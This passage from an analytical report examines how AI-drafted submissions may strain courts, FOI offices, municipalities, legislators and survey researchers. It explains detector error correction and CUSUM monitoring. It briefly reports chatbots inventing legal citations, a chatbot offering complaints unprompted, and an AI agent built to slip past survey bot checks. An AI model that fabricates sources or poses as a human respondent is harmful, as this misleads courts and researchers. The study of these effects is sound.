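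The dataset may reflect this bias. Of its 84 cases, 34 involved only longer or more complex requests, 42 involved both this and a higher number of requests, and just eight involved only a higher number. A surge through a form would usually look like those eight. Such surges may be rare, but the dataset would look much the same if they were common and nobody had connected them with AI.

### Information requests in Australia

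Australia's Freedom of Information (FOI) Act gives people a right to ask government agencies for documents. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees the system, reported in its *Information Awareness Week Canberra seminar opening address* that agencies received 43,456 requests in the year to June 2025, 25% more than the year before. Agencies also made 18% more decisions, a smaller increase than in requests.

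In 2025 ministers proposed a bill to ban anonymous freedom of information (FOI) requests and charge an application fee, and cited AI as one reason for it. The health minister, Mark Butler, said of the anonymous requests that "many of them we're sure are AI bot-generated", Startup Daily reported. The government's main example was eSafety, the online safety regulator, which received 600 requests from a single source in three months. But Startup Daily attributes those requests to a tool for filing FOI requests, not to AI bots.

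The eSafety episode is a poor guide to the national trend. The prime minister dated the regulator's surge to 2023–24, so it can't explain why requests rose across the government in the following year. The surge also came from one source, which makes it easy to notice. The national increase was about 8,700 requests, and if thousands of people sent them in good faith, no single sender would stand out.

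The official guidelines are more cautious than the ministers. An October 2025 update added two paragraphs on requests made with AI or entirely by it, and describes requests without human involvement as a potential development, according to Sparke Helmore's *FOI Guidelines update*. Someone also made an FOI request to the Attorney-General's Department for its evidence about the bots. The department asked for more time and the requester refused, according to the correspondence in Right to Know's *Evidence related to AI bots making FOI requests* (2025).

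Schmitz and colleagues include Australian freedom of information requests in their dataset, although only the rise in requests is well documented, not AI's part in it. Their third test accepts a government's statement that AI is involved. This case shows that the test is weak, because the ministers who blamed AI were defending a fee.

More people are also challenging how agencies handle their requests. People who disagree with an agency's decision can ask the OAIC to review it. These reviews rose from 1,509 to 2,206 (46%) in the year to June 2026, and complaints about FOI handling rose by 52%, according to the OAIC. Hurried agencies may be making worse decisions, which would be an early sign of gradual damage. But chatbots also make it easier to ask for a review, and privacy complaints to the same office rose by 73%, so people may just be complaining more in general. The share of reviews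 in which the OAIC overturns the agency's decision would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Which services are most exposed?

Schmitz and colleagues propose a matrix of 13 factors for judging how exposed a public service is to flooding by AI-generated communications. Factors 1 to 5 cover how likely flooding is, and factors 6 to 13 cover how much damage it would do. Within the second group, factors 6 to 9 cover the service's ability to absorb a surge, which depends on factors such as spare capacity and identity checks, according to Local Government Lawyer's summary, *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*.

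The table applies the matrix to Australian information requests. The ratings are rough judgements, and Schmitz and colleagues did not assign them.

| Factor | Australian information requests | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What AI can do | Chatbots already write usable requests | High |
| 2. Who can get it | Free chatbots are good enough | High |
| 3. How open the channel is | People write in their own words, at any length | High |
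| 4. Effort needed without AI | A short letter, but the writer must know what to ask for | Medium |
| 5. Benefit to the sender | Information, rarely money | Low to medium |
| 6–9. Ability to absorb a surge | Staff search for and read documents by hand | High |
| 10. Rigid budgets and entitlements | The law gives people a right to ask | High |
| 11. Work the law requires | A search and a decision by a deadline | High |
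| 12. Budgets that assume few people claim | No benefit payments to budget for | Low |
| 13. Cost of a successful request | Little beyond the staff time | Low |

The ministers said agencies spent a million hours on FOI requests in 2023–24. The OAIC's figures imply about 34,800 requests that year, or an average of roughly 29 hours each. A chatbot can draft a request in under a minute, and at that average even a small increase in requests can take up a lot of staff time.

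Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest near-term risk at services that offer a financial reward but used to be too complicated for many people, such as tax returns and court claims. Information requests rarely pay anything, which limits how many people will send one, however easy it becomes.

The matrix does not combine the factors into a score, and nobody has tested whether it predicts which services get flooded. It also deals with strain, but an agency short of time before a deadline could avoid strain by searching fewer files. A requester who receives four documents can't tell that a longer search would have found nine, so this kind of nominal review would produce few complaints.

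### Property-tax objections in the Netherlands

Dutch municipalities set an official value for every home each year, the WOZ value, which determines several taxes and can be contested by the owner. Schmitz and colleagues list these objections among the more severe cases in their dataset and classify them as both quantitative and qualitative flooding, but the official count of objections has fallen sharply.

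Objections to property valuations fell during the years in which chatbots spread. Municipalities had received 595,000 objections by June 2023 and 325,000 by the same point in 2024, a drop of 45%, according to *Het was een fijn gesprek maar uw bezwaar helaas te laat* (2025). *Staat van de WOZ 2025* (2025), by the national valuation regulator, Waarderingskamer, reports that owners objected to the value of 3.9% of homes in 2024 and 3.3% in 2025, less than half the rate in 2023. The regulator's *Staat van de WOZ 2026* (2026) reports a further decline.

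The earlier rise came instead from firms that offered to object on an owner's behalf and charged nothing if they lost. ESBL (2025), a research centre in Rotterdam, describes how these firms' share of objections kept growing, along with the workload of municipalities and courts. A change in the law then reduced what the firms could earn from an objection. They still file about half of all objections, but the total is much smaller.

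The firms had already removed most of the effort of objecting (factor 4 in the matrix), which left less for a chatbot to remove. The reform reduced the benefit of objecting (factor 5), at least for the firms. AI may still have encouraged some owners to object, but not enough to offset the reform.

This is hard to reconcile with *When AI floods government services* (2026), by the Dutch research institute TNO and Schmitz, which reports that municipalities are seeing more objections but gives no figures. TNO may mean objections to other decisions, such as permits. WOZ objections may also be flooding municipalities only in the qualitative sense, with fewer objections that each take longer to answer. TNO describes a court case in which a municipality and the judges spent a lot of time refuting arguments based on sources that ChatGPT had probably invented.

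A municipality would need to record handling times to settle this. With 45% fewer objections, the average objection would have to take about 83% longer to handle before the total work returned to its 2023 level. A single court case is little evidence for such a large increase.

### Benefit claims and complaints

The most striking figures on benefits come from the German social courts described earlier. In Britain, appeals against benefit decisions have risen by more than 60% since 2022, according to an opinion piece in Computer Weekly. The timing fits the spread of chatbots, but appeals also rise when an office receives more claims or refuses more of them. Appeals per refusal would better show whether people had become more willing to appeal.

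More claims may also mean that a service is reaching more of the people it is for. Many budgets assume that some eligible people will never apply, and Schmitz and colleagues note that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its forecasts on past claiming rates. If a pensioner claims a payment she is entitled to because a chatbot told her about it, the department has to pay out money it had not budgeted for, but its decision is no worse.

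Complaints are different because a longer complaint doesn't necessarily help the person who sends it. British schools report a sharp rise in parents' complaints that are long, AI-drafted, and confident but wrong about the law, according to *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints* by CMS, a law firm that advises on such complaints. Staff have to work out what the parent wants and check cited laws that may not exist. CMS says accusations and legal threats can also make staff defensive, turning a problem that a conversation might have solved into a formal dispute. CMS gives no counts, so the size of the increase is unclear.

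Chatbots can also suggest complaining to people who had not thought of it. In *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), mySociety, a British charity that runs websites for reporting potholes and requesting official documents, gives the example of a chatbot that offers, unprompted, to draft a complaint. If such offers are common, a small change in a chatbot's behavior could alter how many complaints reach thousands of offices. An office could not see this in its own files, but the AI company could count how often its chatbot made the offer.

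### Election offices

There is little evidence that good-faith use of AI is gradually damaging elections. The clearest examples of strain on election offices involve organised campaigns, and the best documented one, the wave of records requests in Maricopa County, began before ChatGPT was released.

Schmitz and colleagues' dataset includes challenges to voter rolls in the United States, in which someone claims that a registered voter is not eligible, for example because the voter has moved away. The election office must decide whether the claim is good enough to act on and may have to investigate. Schmitz and colleagues classify these challenges as both quantitative and qualitative flooding and mention them as an example of organised, adversarial campaigns. Because the people who file them act together, this is not slow erosion as defined here, even if they sincerely believe that the rolls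 are full of errors.

Gradual damage could happen without an organized campaign. A resident who reads a rumour about dead voters could ask a chatbot to compare public lists and draft a challenge to each name that looks wrong. If a few hundred residents did this separately, a county office could receive thousands of names. If it received 10,000, for example, and needed 15 minutes to check each one, the work would take 2,500 hours. That is more than a full-time employee works in a year, and the office can't postpone election day to finish.

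Staff who hurried could leave an ineligible person on the roll or remove an eligible voter. The first mistake usually does no visible harm. The second is more serious, and the voter may not find out until she tries to vote. An office could look for wrongful removals by counting the people it removed and later had to restore. That count would miss voters who never tried to vote or who gave up when they were turned away.

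The experience of other government offices suggests that records requests and complaints to election offices could increase in the same way, since election offices also have to answer letters from the public. But this is weak evidence, and the documented cases don't show that it has happened.

### Legislators' mail

Well before chatbots became popular, researchers showed that AI could write convincing letters to legislators. In 2020, Cornell University political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether state legislators would answer letters from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes, and GPT-3 produced its own after training on theirs. The researchers sent more than 7,000 legislators 32,000 emails, half of them written by GPT-3, according to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When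 ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*.

Legislators answered emails written by GPT-3 and emails written by people at nearly the same rate. Kreps and Kriner report in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that the overall difference was 2%, with no difference on three of the six issues. A reply to an AI-written email shows that an office spent some effort on a letter no constituent had written, but it doesn't prove that anyone took the letter seriously, because many offices send standard answers. Today's models write far better than GPT-3, so legislators would probably find the difference even harder to spot now.

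The experiment showed what an impersonator could do, but it provides little evidence of what legislators actually receive. Some evidence comes from British MPs' offices. *The Slop Gap* (Davey, 2026) reports a 2026 survey in which staff estimated that they were receiving twice as many emails as a year earlier, and 64% said they were struggling to meet the demands of the job, up from less than half. Davey worked in an MP's office for 18 months and argues that MPs should be free to use AI for some replies.

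These are estimates by busy staff, and a mail server count would be more reliable. Davey also blames much of the growth on click-to-send campaigns, in which a constituent fills in a web form that sends the MP a prepared email. Such campaigns don't need AI. They are organised, but most participants presumably agree with the message, so the campaigns fall somewhere between a coordinated attack and the unconnected good-faith letters that would cause slow erosion.

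Either way, the office loses time. Davey recalls that answering one of these campaigns took hours, even with a bulk reply, while each email had taken its sender less than a minute. Some constituents then complained that the reply was impersonal. This work leaves less time for people who need help with a visa or a benefit claim, and delays to their cases may be the first real damage.

Legislators could also misjudge what voters care about. mySociety warns against systems that use the number of messages to measure how strongly people feel, because AI makes that number less informative. Suppose an MP used to get 40 handwritten letters about a hospital closure and 10 about parking. If AI makes it easy to write about either, she might get 200 about each. She could no longer tell from the totals that the closure mattered more, even if every letter came from a real constituent who meant it.

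### Opinion surveys

Parties, officials and journalists also learn what voters want from online surveys. Pollsters want a fixed number of answers, so an AI respondent takes a real person's place instead of adding to the total. This makes the results less accurate without changing the pollster's workload.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answered survey questions much as a person would and got past the usual checks, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Westwood concludes in the abstract that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human, according to the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025).

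A small number of such answers could change the result of a poll in a close race. If 1,000 people split evenly between two candidates, replacing 50 of them with AI respondents that all back the same candidate would turn a tie into a lead of about five points. This assumes somebody wants to influence the poll. AI respondents that answered at random would not change the tie, but would make a real lead look smaller.

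Westwood's experiment does not show how many answers in ordinary surveys come from AI. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) agree that AI poses problems for surveys but argue that Westwood overstates them and mixes up different risks. The journal that published his paper rejected their reply. One member of the group works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it. A study with similar ties to Prolific found that chatbots were not yet infiltrating survey data, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. An outside expert on survey fraud called the study rigorous but saw coordinated fraud by people as part of a broader problem.

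Much of what looks like bot activity comes from people. The Association for Psychological Science describes an investigation by the researcher Litman, who found an international trade in survey accounts and in advice on how to get into paid surveys. Many of the suspicious answers came from people abroad who knew little English. They were acting in bad faith, but for money and with no apparent political aim.

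The closest example of gradual damage here is real participants letting chatbots word their answers. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, studied people who did this when a survey asked them to answer in their own words, and considered whether it makes answers more alike. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain why she is worried about housing may still give her honest opinion. But if the chatbot replaces her account of a damp flat with a general paragraph about affordability, the pollster loses the detail the question was meant to collect.

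## How can an institution measure how much of its input is AI-written?

An office usually has to estimate its *AI share*, the proportion of submissions written wholly or partly with AI, from the text. Few people mention that they used a chatbot, and a letter carries no record of how its author wrote it. Detectors such as Pangram, which produced many of the figures for courts and journals, can process thousands of files. But they miss some AI-written texts and wrongly flag some human ones, so the office has to correct the flagged percentage for both errors to estimate the AI share.

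### How detectors work

Developers train a detector on human-written and AI-written texts to recognize patterns that distinguish them, such as how often certain words appear. The detector gives each new text a score, often between 0 and 1, and flags the text as AI-written if the score reaches a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts it flags, and the detection rate is the share of AI-written texts it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so reducing false accusations also means missing more AI-written text.

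An AI detector returns only a label and a score, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out. Neither the office nor the writer can check that result, as they could if a plagiarism checker showed them the copied passage. Most detectors are also unreliable on short texts. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools and universities, suggests a minimum of 300 words, and few answers on a government form are that long.

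### Why a share is easier to estimate than a single case

Suppose a detector flags 18% of a court's complaints. Some of those are AI-written complaints that it caught, and the rest are human-written ones that it flagged by mistake. If the court knows both error rates, it can work back to the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 18% of texts as AI-written. If its false-positive rate is 0.1% and its detection rate is 96%, the true share is (18 − 0.1) / (96 − 0.1), or 18.7%. If its false-positive rate is 10% and its detection rate is 70%, the true share is (18 − 10) / (70 − 10), or 13.3%.

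At those weaker rates, 1,000 complaints would include about 133 written with AI, and the detector would flag 93 of them, along with 87 of the 867 human-written ones. A judge who accused someone of using AI because their complaint was flagged would be wrong almost half the time. The court could still estimate its AI share, because it needs to know only how many of the 180 flags are false, not which ones.

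Checking more complaints reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct a wrong estimate of the error rate. If the court assumed a false-positive rate of 5% when it was really 10%, it would estimate an AI share of 20% instead of 13.3%.

Researchers can also estimate the AI-written share of a set of texts without judging each text. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) introduced a way to do this for peer reviews at AI conferences. The researchers had a language model write reviews from the instructions given to human reviewers. They measured how often words appeared in these reviews and in human-written ones, then looked for the mixture of the two that best matched the reviews they wanted to assess.

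As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose "commendable" appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of AI-written ones. If it appears in 2% of the new sentences, AI wrote about a quarter of them. The real method combines many words, and the researchers tested it on mixtures with a known share of AI-written text. According to *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), the method suggested that AI had modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text soon after ChatGPT's release.

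### The test of 1,600 federal complaints

Shah and Levy ran Pangram on 200 randomly chosen federal civil complaints per year from 2019 to 2026. They removed the header that the courts' filing system adds and counted a complaint as flagged if Pangram gave any positive probability of AI text. Only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 was flagged. The flagged share rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026.

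The older complaints make this test much more convincing because nearly all of them date from before ChatGPT, so a flag on one is almost certainly a mistake. One flag in 800 complaints is about 0.1%, and even allowing for chance, the false-positive rate for these complaints is unlikely to be above 0.7%. A rate of 10% would have produced about 80 flags.

Each year's sample is small. In 2026, 36 of 200 complaints were flagged, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 24% for the flagged share. The complaints came from a public archive that depends on uploads by users of a browser extension, who are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and researchers, so complaints by people without lawyers are underrepresented. If those people use AI more than lawyers do, the flagged share across all federal complaints is higher than in the sample.

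Shah and Levy had no complaints known to be AI-written, so they could not measure the detection rate themselves. They relied on an audit (Jabarian and Imas, 2025, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*) that tested four detectors on 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020. For each passage, four AI models wrote a version of similar length and content. The ranges below cover all four models and thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.

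| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.1% | 0.5–3.8% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.2–3.0% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1–0.3% | 1.5–42% |
| RoBERTa (free, open-source) | 90–98% | 0.2–4.6% |

RoBERTa missed very little AI text only because it flagged almost everything. Pangram's highest miss rate was 3.8%, which corresponds to the 96% detection rate in the first calculation above.

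Originality.ai flagged 30% of the comments in the Education Department docket on student aid as AI-written. If the detector made errors there at the audit's rates, shown in the table, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to just over 50%. This range is only a rough guide, because the audit included no public comments and used older AI models.

### Legal text and non-native writers

Georgetown Law objects that Pangram is a proprietary black box and that the audit of it included no legal text. The second objection is valid, because Jabarian and Imas tested only news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés. Georgetown Law adds that detectors wrongly flag text by people writing in a second language and often miss paraphrased or partly rewritten text. It cites a study in which paraphrasing cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%.

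False flags make the estimate too high, while missed AI text makes it too low. If Pangram caught only 70% of AI-written complaints but still wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, the true share in 2026 would be 25.6%, not 18.7%. The paraphrasing problem therefore makes the exact figure less certain, but it suggests that people use AI more than Shah and Levy found.

The concern about non-native writers goes back to a 2023 study of seven detectors. One of them flagged nearly 98% of a set of English-test essays by Chinese students as AI-written, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). Those detectors are now old, but the likely cause of their errors remains. *Style as a Confound* (2026) links the errors to a narrower vocabulary, simpler sentences and more repetition, which are also common in AI text.

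Shah and Levy's older complaints cannot fully settle this, because the archive holds few from people without lawyers. If many of the new plaintiffs write in a second language, as the immigration applicants in Vermont may, the false-positive rate could have risen since 2022. But that is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged 20% of complaints by non-native writers, those writers would have to file about 90% of all complaints for the flagged share to reach 18% without any AI use.

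An institution that compares everybody's writing to one baseline could mistake a group's usual style for AI. It can check for this bias by running the detector on old files from different groups. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) estimates the AI share of scientific papers twice for each combination of country and field, once against a common sample of human writing and once against a sample from that group. It also runs the test on papers from 2021, when the true share should have been close to zero.

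Cohen-Sasson also used a baseline in the test for AI-like complaints described earlier, subtracting the share of complaints that the test flagged before ChatGPT. This left an increase of 13.9 percentage points among complaints not written on a court form. The increase was only 4.3 points among complaints on court forms, which leave less room for free writing. For complaints not on a form, a stricter threshold gave an increase of 10.3 points and a looser one gave 15.4.

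Subtracting the baseline corrects for false positives but not for AI text the test misses, because it gives only the numerator of the correction formula. For example, if the test caught 60% of AI-written complaints and wrongly flagged 4% of the others, an increase of 13.9 points would mean a true AI-written share of about 25%.

### Stanford's study of four state courts

Both federal studies lacked *ground truth*, meaning examples for which researchers already know the right answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* explains that a Stanford team found such examples in filings that judges had caught citing nonexistent cases. AI almost certainly helped to produce those filings. The team combined filings from Charlotin's database of such decisions with a set of controls to make a benchmark called PhantomDocket. It draws on nearly 1,000 filings with fake citations flagged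 by judges, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026).

The results support Georgetown Law's concern about legal text. Pangram and another detector, EditLens, either failed to recognise the AI-assisted filings or needed extensive tuning. Legal writing uses a narrow vocabulary and a lot of standard wording, which gives detectors fewer clues. One detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings.

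Despite this wide range, the correction formula can turn very different results into similar estimates. In the table below, the 10% and the 98% come from Stanford's study, and the other figures are invented.

| | Strict setting | Middle setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| New complaints flagged | 10% | 28% | 98% |
| Pre-ChatGPT complaints flagged | 0% | 2% | 97% |
| Known AI-written complaints flagged | 30% | 80% | 100% |
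| Corrected AI share | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Corrected share if the false-positive rate is one point higher | 31% | 32% | 0% |

All three settings give the same estimate when the error rates are right. The lenient one is useless in practice, because a mistake of one percentage point in those rates cancels the whole estimate. A court should therefore choose the setting by testing it on old complaints and known AI-written ones, and publish both error rates with the result.

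Stanford's calibration method, ScoreMix, also uses two reference groups. It adjusts the detectors' output to show how many new filings resemble the ones with fake citations more than those from before ChatGPT. By this measure, the share of examined complaints in Santa Clara with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED notes that the figure leaves out debt collection cases.

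Focal News reports that in Santa Clara, the share of complaints from people without lawyers that showed signs of AI rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, and that about a third of lawyers' complaints also showed signs of AI. Together, these figures imply that lawyers filed most of the complaints in the study. A court that published only the overall share would miss how quickly people without lawyers had taken up AI.

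PhantomDocket has its own bias, because people who leave invented cases in a filing are probably less careful than most. Someone who checks every citation may also rewrite the text, which makes it harder to detect. ScoreMix could therefore miss many careful users, and Stanford HAI describes its estimates as conservative. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, so calibration may also work less well for lawyers. A fake citation shows that AI contributed to a filing, but doesn't establish that it wrote the whole text.

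Researchers have plenty of new material for updating the benchmark. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters in which AI had made something up, 1,264 of them from 2026. The paper also reports that invented citations did not consistently become rarer across eight generations of ChatGPT models. If future models stop inventing cases, researchers will lose this source of known examples.

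Shah and Levy write that most federal district courts now require lawyers to certify whether they used AI. Courts could use filings where lawyers say they did as examples of AI-assisted writing by more careful users, although a lawyer's denial would not prove that a filing was human-written. A journal or benefits office could create its own examples by asking people to draft submissions with current chatbots and then edit them as an ordinary author or applicant would.

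### Why a flat series can hide growth

An office that tracks the share of input flagged as AI-written over several years also has to track the detection rate. In this invented example, AI use more than doubles while the detector gets worse at finding it. The example has no false positives, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True AI share | 20% | 30% | 45% |
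| Detection rate | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Flagged share | 18% | 18% | 18% |

The Stanford researchers expect AI text to become harder to detect as AI companies train their models to write more like people. Users can also hide the signs of AI with software that rewrites the text. When Jabarian and Imas tried one such tool, GPTZero missed about half or more of the AI text in most genres, but Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages.

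Ordinary editing makes AI use harder to measure, even when no one intends to deceive. *LLM-as-a-Coauthor* (2024) found that detectors treated mixed human and AI text as something in between, and generally did badly when AI had only polished a person's draft. *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026) describes mixed text as widespread, and found that simply training a detector on examples of it did not improve detection. An office also has to decide whether a polished draft counts as AI-written, and keep the same definition from year to year.

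A detector's accuracy also depends on the type of text. *SnapJudge* (2026), which proposes a rival detector for scientific writing, found that the newest version of Pangram caught only 32% of AI-written mathematical proofs when judged by Pangram's own labels. In the earlier audit, Pangram caught at least 96% of AI-written passages in everyday genres. An office that receives technical documents can't assume that the rates for ordinary prose apply to them.

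The flagged share may also jump when the vendor releases a better version of the detector, which would distort the series. To avoid this, the office should keep a random sample of submissions from each year and run all the samples through the new version. It should also remeasure the detection rate on text from current chatbots and the false-positive rate on files from before ChatGPT. However, the office can't tell from those old files whether people have since picked up chatbots' habits in their own writing.

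Jabarian and Imas recommend regular public audits of detectors, similar to the stress tests that regulators run on banks. Checking 1,000 texts with Pangram would cost roughly $23 at the average price they found, about 2.3 cents a passage, though long court filings would cost more. Benefit claims and some court files contain private information, so an office may need a detector it can run on its own computers.

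### AI share measures use, not harm

Even a perfectly accurate measure of how much input is AI-written would not show whether that input was any good. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford HAI who did not work on the state-court study, told Focal News that using AI to draft a document "doesn't imply anything about quality". Dan Ho, one of the study's co-authors, thinks AI could improve complaints by people who otherwise have little access to legal knowledge. He also worries about AI-written arguments that cite real cases but that nobody should rely on. A detector could flag both the improved complaints and those with unreliable arguments.

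The AI share also doesn't measure how much extra work an institution receives. If everyone who already files complaints started using a chatbot to write them, the AI share would reach 100% even though the number of cases stayed the same. Tashea, a critic of Shah and Levy's study, told MLex that nobody has been able to establish whether AI is producing lawsuits that would not otherwise have reached court.

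A low AI share can also be misleading. If AI wrote 10% of an office's submissions and each of those took five times as long to read as the others, the AI-written submissions would take more than a third of the staff's reading time.

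## Which routine figures change before outcomes get worse?

An office can look for signs of overload without knowing who used AI. Its case-management software usually records when each file arrived, how long it is, what staff did with it and when they closed it. The table below sorts ten figures from such records into input (what people send), work (what staff do with it) and outcome (what results). Each can also change for harmless reasons.

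| Stage | Figure | What a change could mean | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Number of submissions | A rise leaves staff less time for each file | A new law gives more people a reason to write |
| Input | Average length | A rise means each file takes longer to read | A new form asks for more documents |
| Input | Share of first-time senders | A rise suggests that people who once gave up now apply | An outreach campaign worked |
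| Work | Entries per case | A rise means more motions and replies to deal with | The court now logs routine notices it used to leave out |
| Work | Reviewer invitations per completed review | A rise suggests that reviewers are overloaded | A new editor has few contacts |
| Work | Minutes per file | A fall suggests that staff examine less | Better software finds the relevant pages faster |
| Work | Decisions issued in batches | A rise suggests that staff decide by type without reading each file | Staff read similar files together, then sign them all at once |
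| Outcome | Delay | A rise means work is outrunning staff time | Staff are closing very old cases, which raises the average |
| Outcome | Reversals on appeal | A rise suggests that more first decisions are wrong | A higher court changed the law |
| Outcome | Retractions | A rise suggests that more flawed papers got through review | The journal started checking its old papers |

Input figures change early, but they are a poor measure of how well staff are coping. Reversals and retractions change late. Workload figures are the best compromise. In the US federal courts, for example, docket entries per self-represented case rose while the time to finish a case barely changed.

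Delay is the hardest to read, because nominal review can keep it level or even shorten it.

It often helps to combine two figures, because neither may look alarming alone. If files get 20% longer while minutes per file stay the same, staff are spending 17% less time on each page. If delay has also stayed level and nobody has bought better software, hurried reading is a likely explanation.

Few offices record minutes per file, but many could estimate them from time stamps. If an official opens a 60-page appeal at 10:02 and issues the decision at 10:09, she probably did not read it all. Time stamps also reveal batches, such as 40 refusals issued in five minutes. These estimates are rough, since someone may have read the file on paper the day before, but a change in the typical time between opening a file and issuing the decision is still worth investigating. Counting first-time senders takes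 more care, because a regular correspondent with a new email address looks like a newcomer.

### Adding up small changes

Most offices would notice if the average filing doubled in length overnight, but a slow rise is harder to separate from ordinary variation. The usual measure of that variation is the *standard deviation*, roughly how far a figure typically differs from its average. A simple alarm goes off when one month's figure is more than three standard deviations from the baseline. If the monthly average is normally about 20 pages, with a standard deviation of 2, the upper limit is 26 pages. Filings could lengthen to an average of 22 pages and stay there for years with hardly a month above 26.

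That alarm ignores everything except the latest month. The *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of the excess instead. Factories use it to catch machines that are drifting out of adjustment, and Maghsoodloo (2013), in the course notes *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, gives gradual shifts as its main use. The version that watches for a rise is:

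S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

Here *z*(*t*) is this period's distance from the baseline in standard deviations, and *S* starts at zero. An alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a chosen limit, *h*. Bourazas (2026) explains the other parts of the formula in the lecture notes *Statistical Process Control*. A plain running total would wander further from zero by chance even if nothing had changed. Subtracting the allowance *k* each period lowers the total, so only a persistent rise can push it up. Resetting a negative total to zero stops a few low months from cancelling out a later rise. The best *k* is half the shift one wants to detect, so *k* = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

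The example below uses invented page counts, with the same baseline of 20 pages and standard deviation of 2. It sets *k* at 0.5 and *h* at 5.

| Month | Average pages | z | z − 0.5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 21 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 22 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 23 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 22 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 24 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
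| 8 | 21 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 23 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 24 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

The alarm sounds in month 10, although no month came near the 26-page limit. The estimated start of the change is the month after *S* was last at zero, which here is month 5. Filings have averaged 22.8 pages since then, 14% above the baseline. The office can now look for possible causes around month 5, such as a new form or a popular new chatbot.

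*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an open textbook, compares how many periods the two methods take on average, using charts that detect both rises and falls.

| Size of the shift | Three-standard-deviation limit | Cumulative sum (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 | 4.0 |
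| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

With monthly figures, the cumulative sum detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 10 months, while the simple limit takes nearly four years. The cumulative sum also gives fewer false alarms. The simple limit is slightly faster for very large jumps, so many users run both, according to the textbook.

These times assume that the average jumps once and stays at its new level, but slow erosion may not follow that pattern. Suppose the average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation every month. Ignoring random variation, the cumulative sum passes 5 in month 15, when the average is already 1.5 standard deviations too high. The simple limit has about an even chance of triggering an alarm by month 19, so the cumulative sum still detects the change earlier, but by months rather than years.

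Counting weekly instead of monthly speeds up detection less than one might expect, because weekly totals vary more in proportion to their size. A shift of one standard deviation in the monthly figure is only about half a standard deviation in the weekly one, and takes around 40 weeks, or about nine months, to detect.

The method also needs an accurate baseline. With only 16 months of earlier data, an office could easily misjudge the true average by a quarter of a standard deviation. According to tables from the software company SAS, a chart that detects only rises should give a false alarm about every 931 periods if its baseline is correct. If the baseline is a quarter of a standard deviation too low, the chart will give one every 142 periods. If the baseline is too high by the same amount, the chart will take 17 periods instead of 10 to detect a real rise of one standard deviation.

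Many office figures also violate the assumption that each period is independent of the last. This month's backlog consists largely of last month's, so one bad month can look like a trend. In an example from Bourazas, each value carries over half of the previous deviation, and a chart designed to give a false alarm every 200 periods gives one every 38. The usual remedy is to use data from the baseline period to predict each month from the months before it, then chart only the prediction errors. An office could avoid much of the problem by charting new arrivals instead of the backlog.

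### What false alarms cost

One false alarm every 931 months, or 78 years, is tolerable on a single chart. But an administrator who tracked ten figures in each of the 94 US federal district courts would have 940 charts and about one false alarm every month. Raising *h* from 5 to 6 lengthens the gap between false alarms on each chart to 2,553 months, according to the SAS tables, and delays the discovery of a one-standard-deviation shift by only two months.

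Since 2007, Imperial College London has used cumulative sum charts to look for unexpectedly high death rates in 122 diagnoses and procedures at around 135 English hospital trusts, adjusting for patients' age, illness and other risks. Soon after it started, the system helped trigger the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, where each death could have looked like ordinary bad luck. The investigation found severe failings in emergency care.

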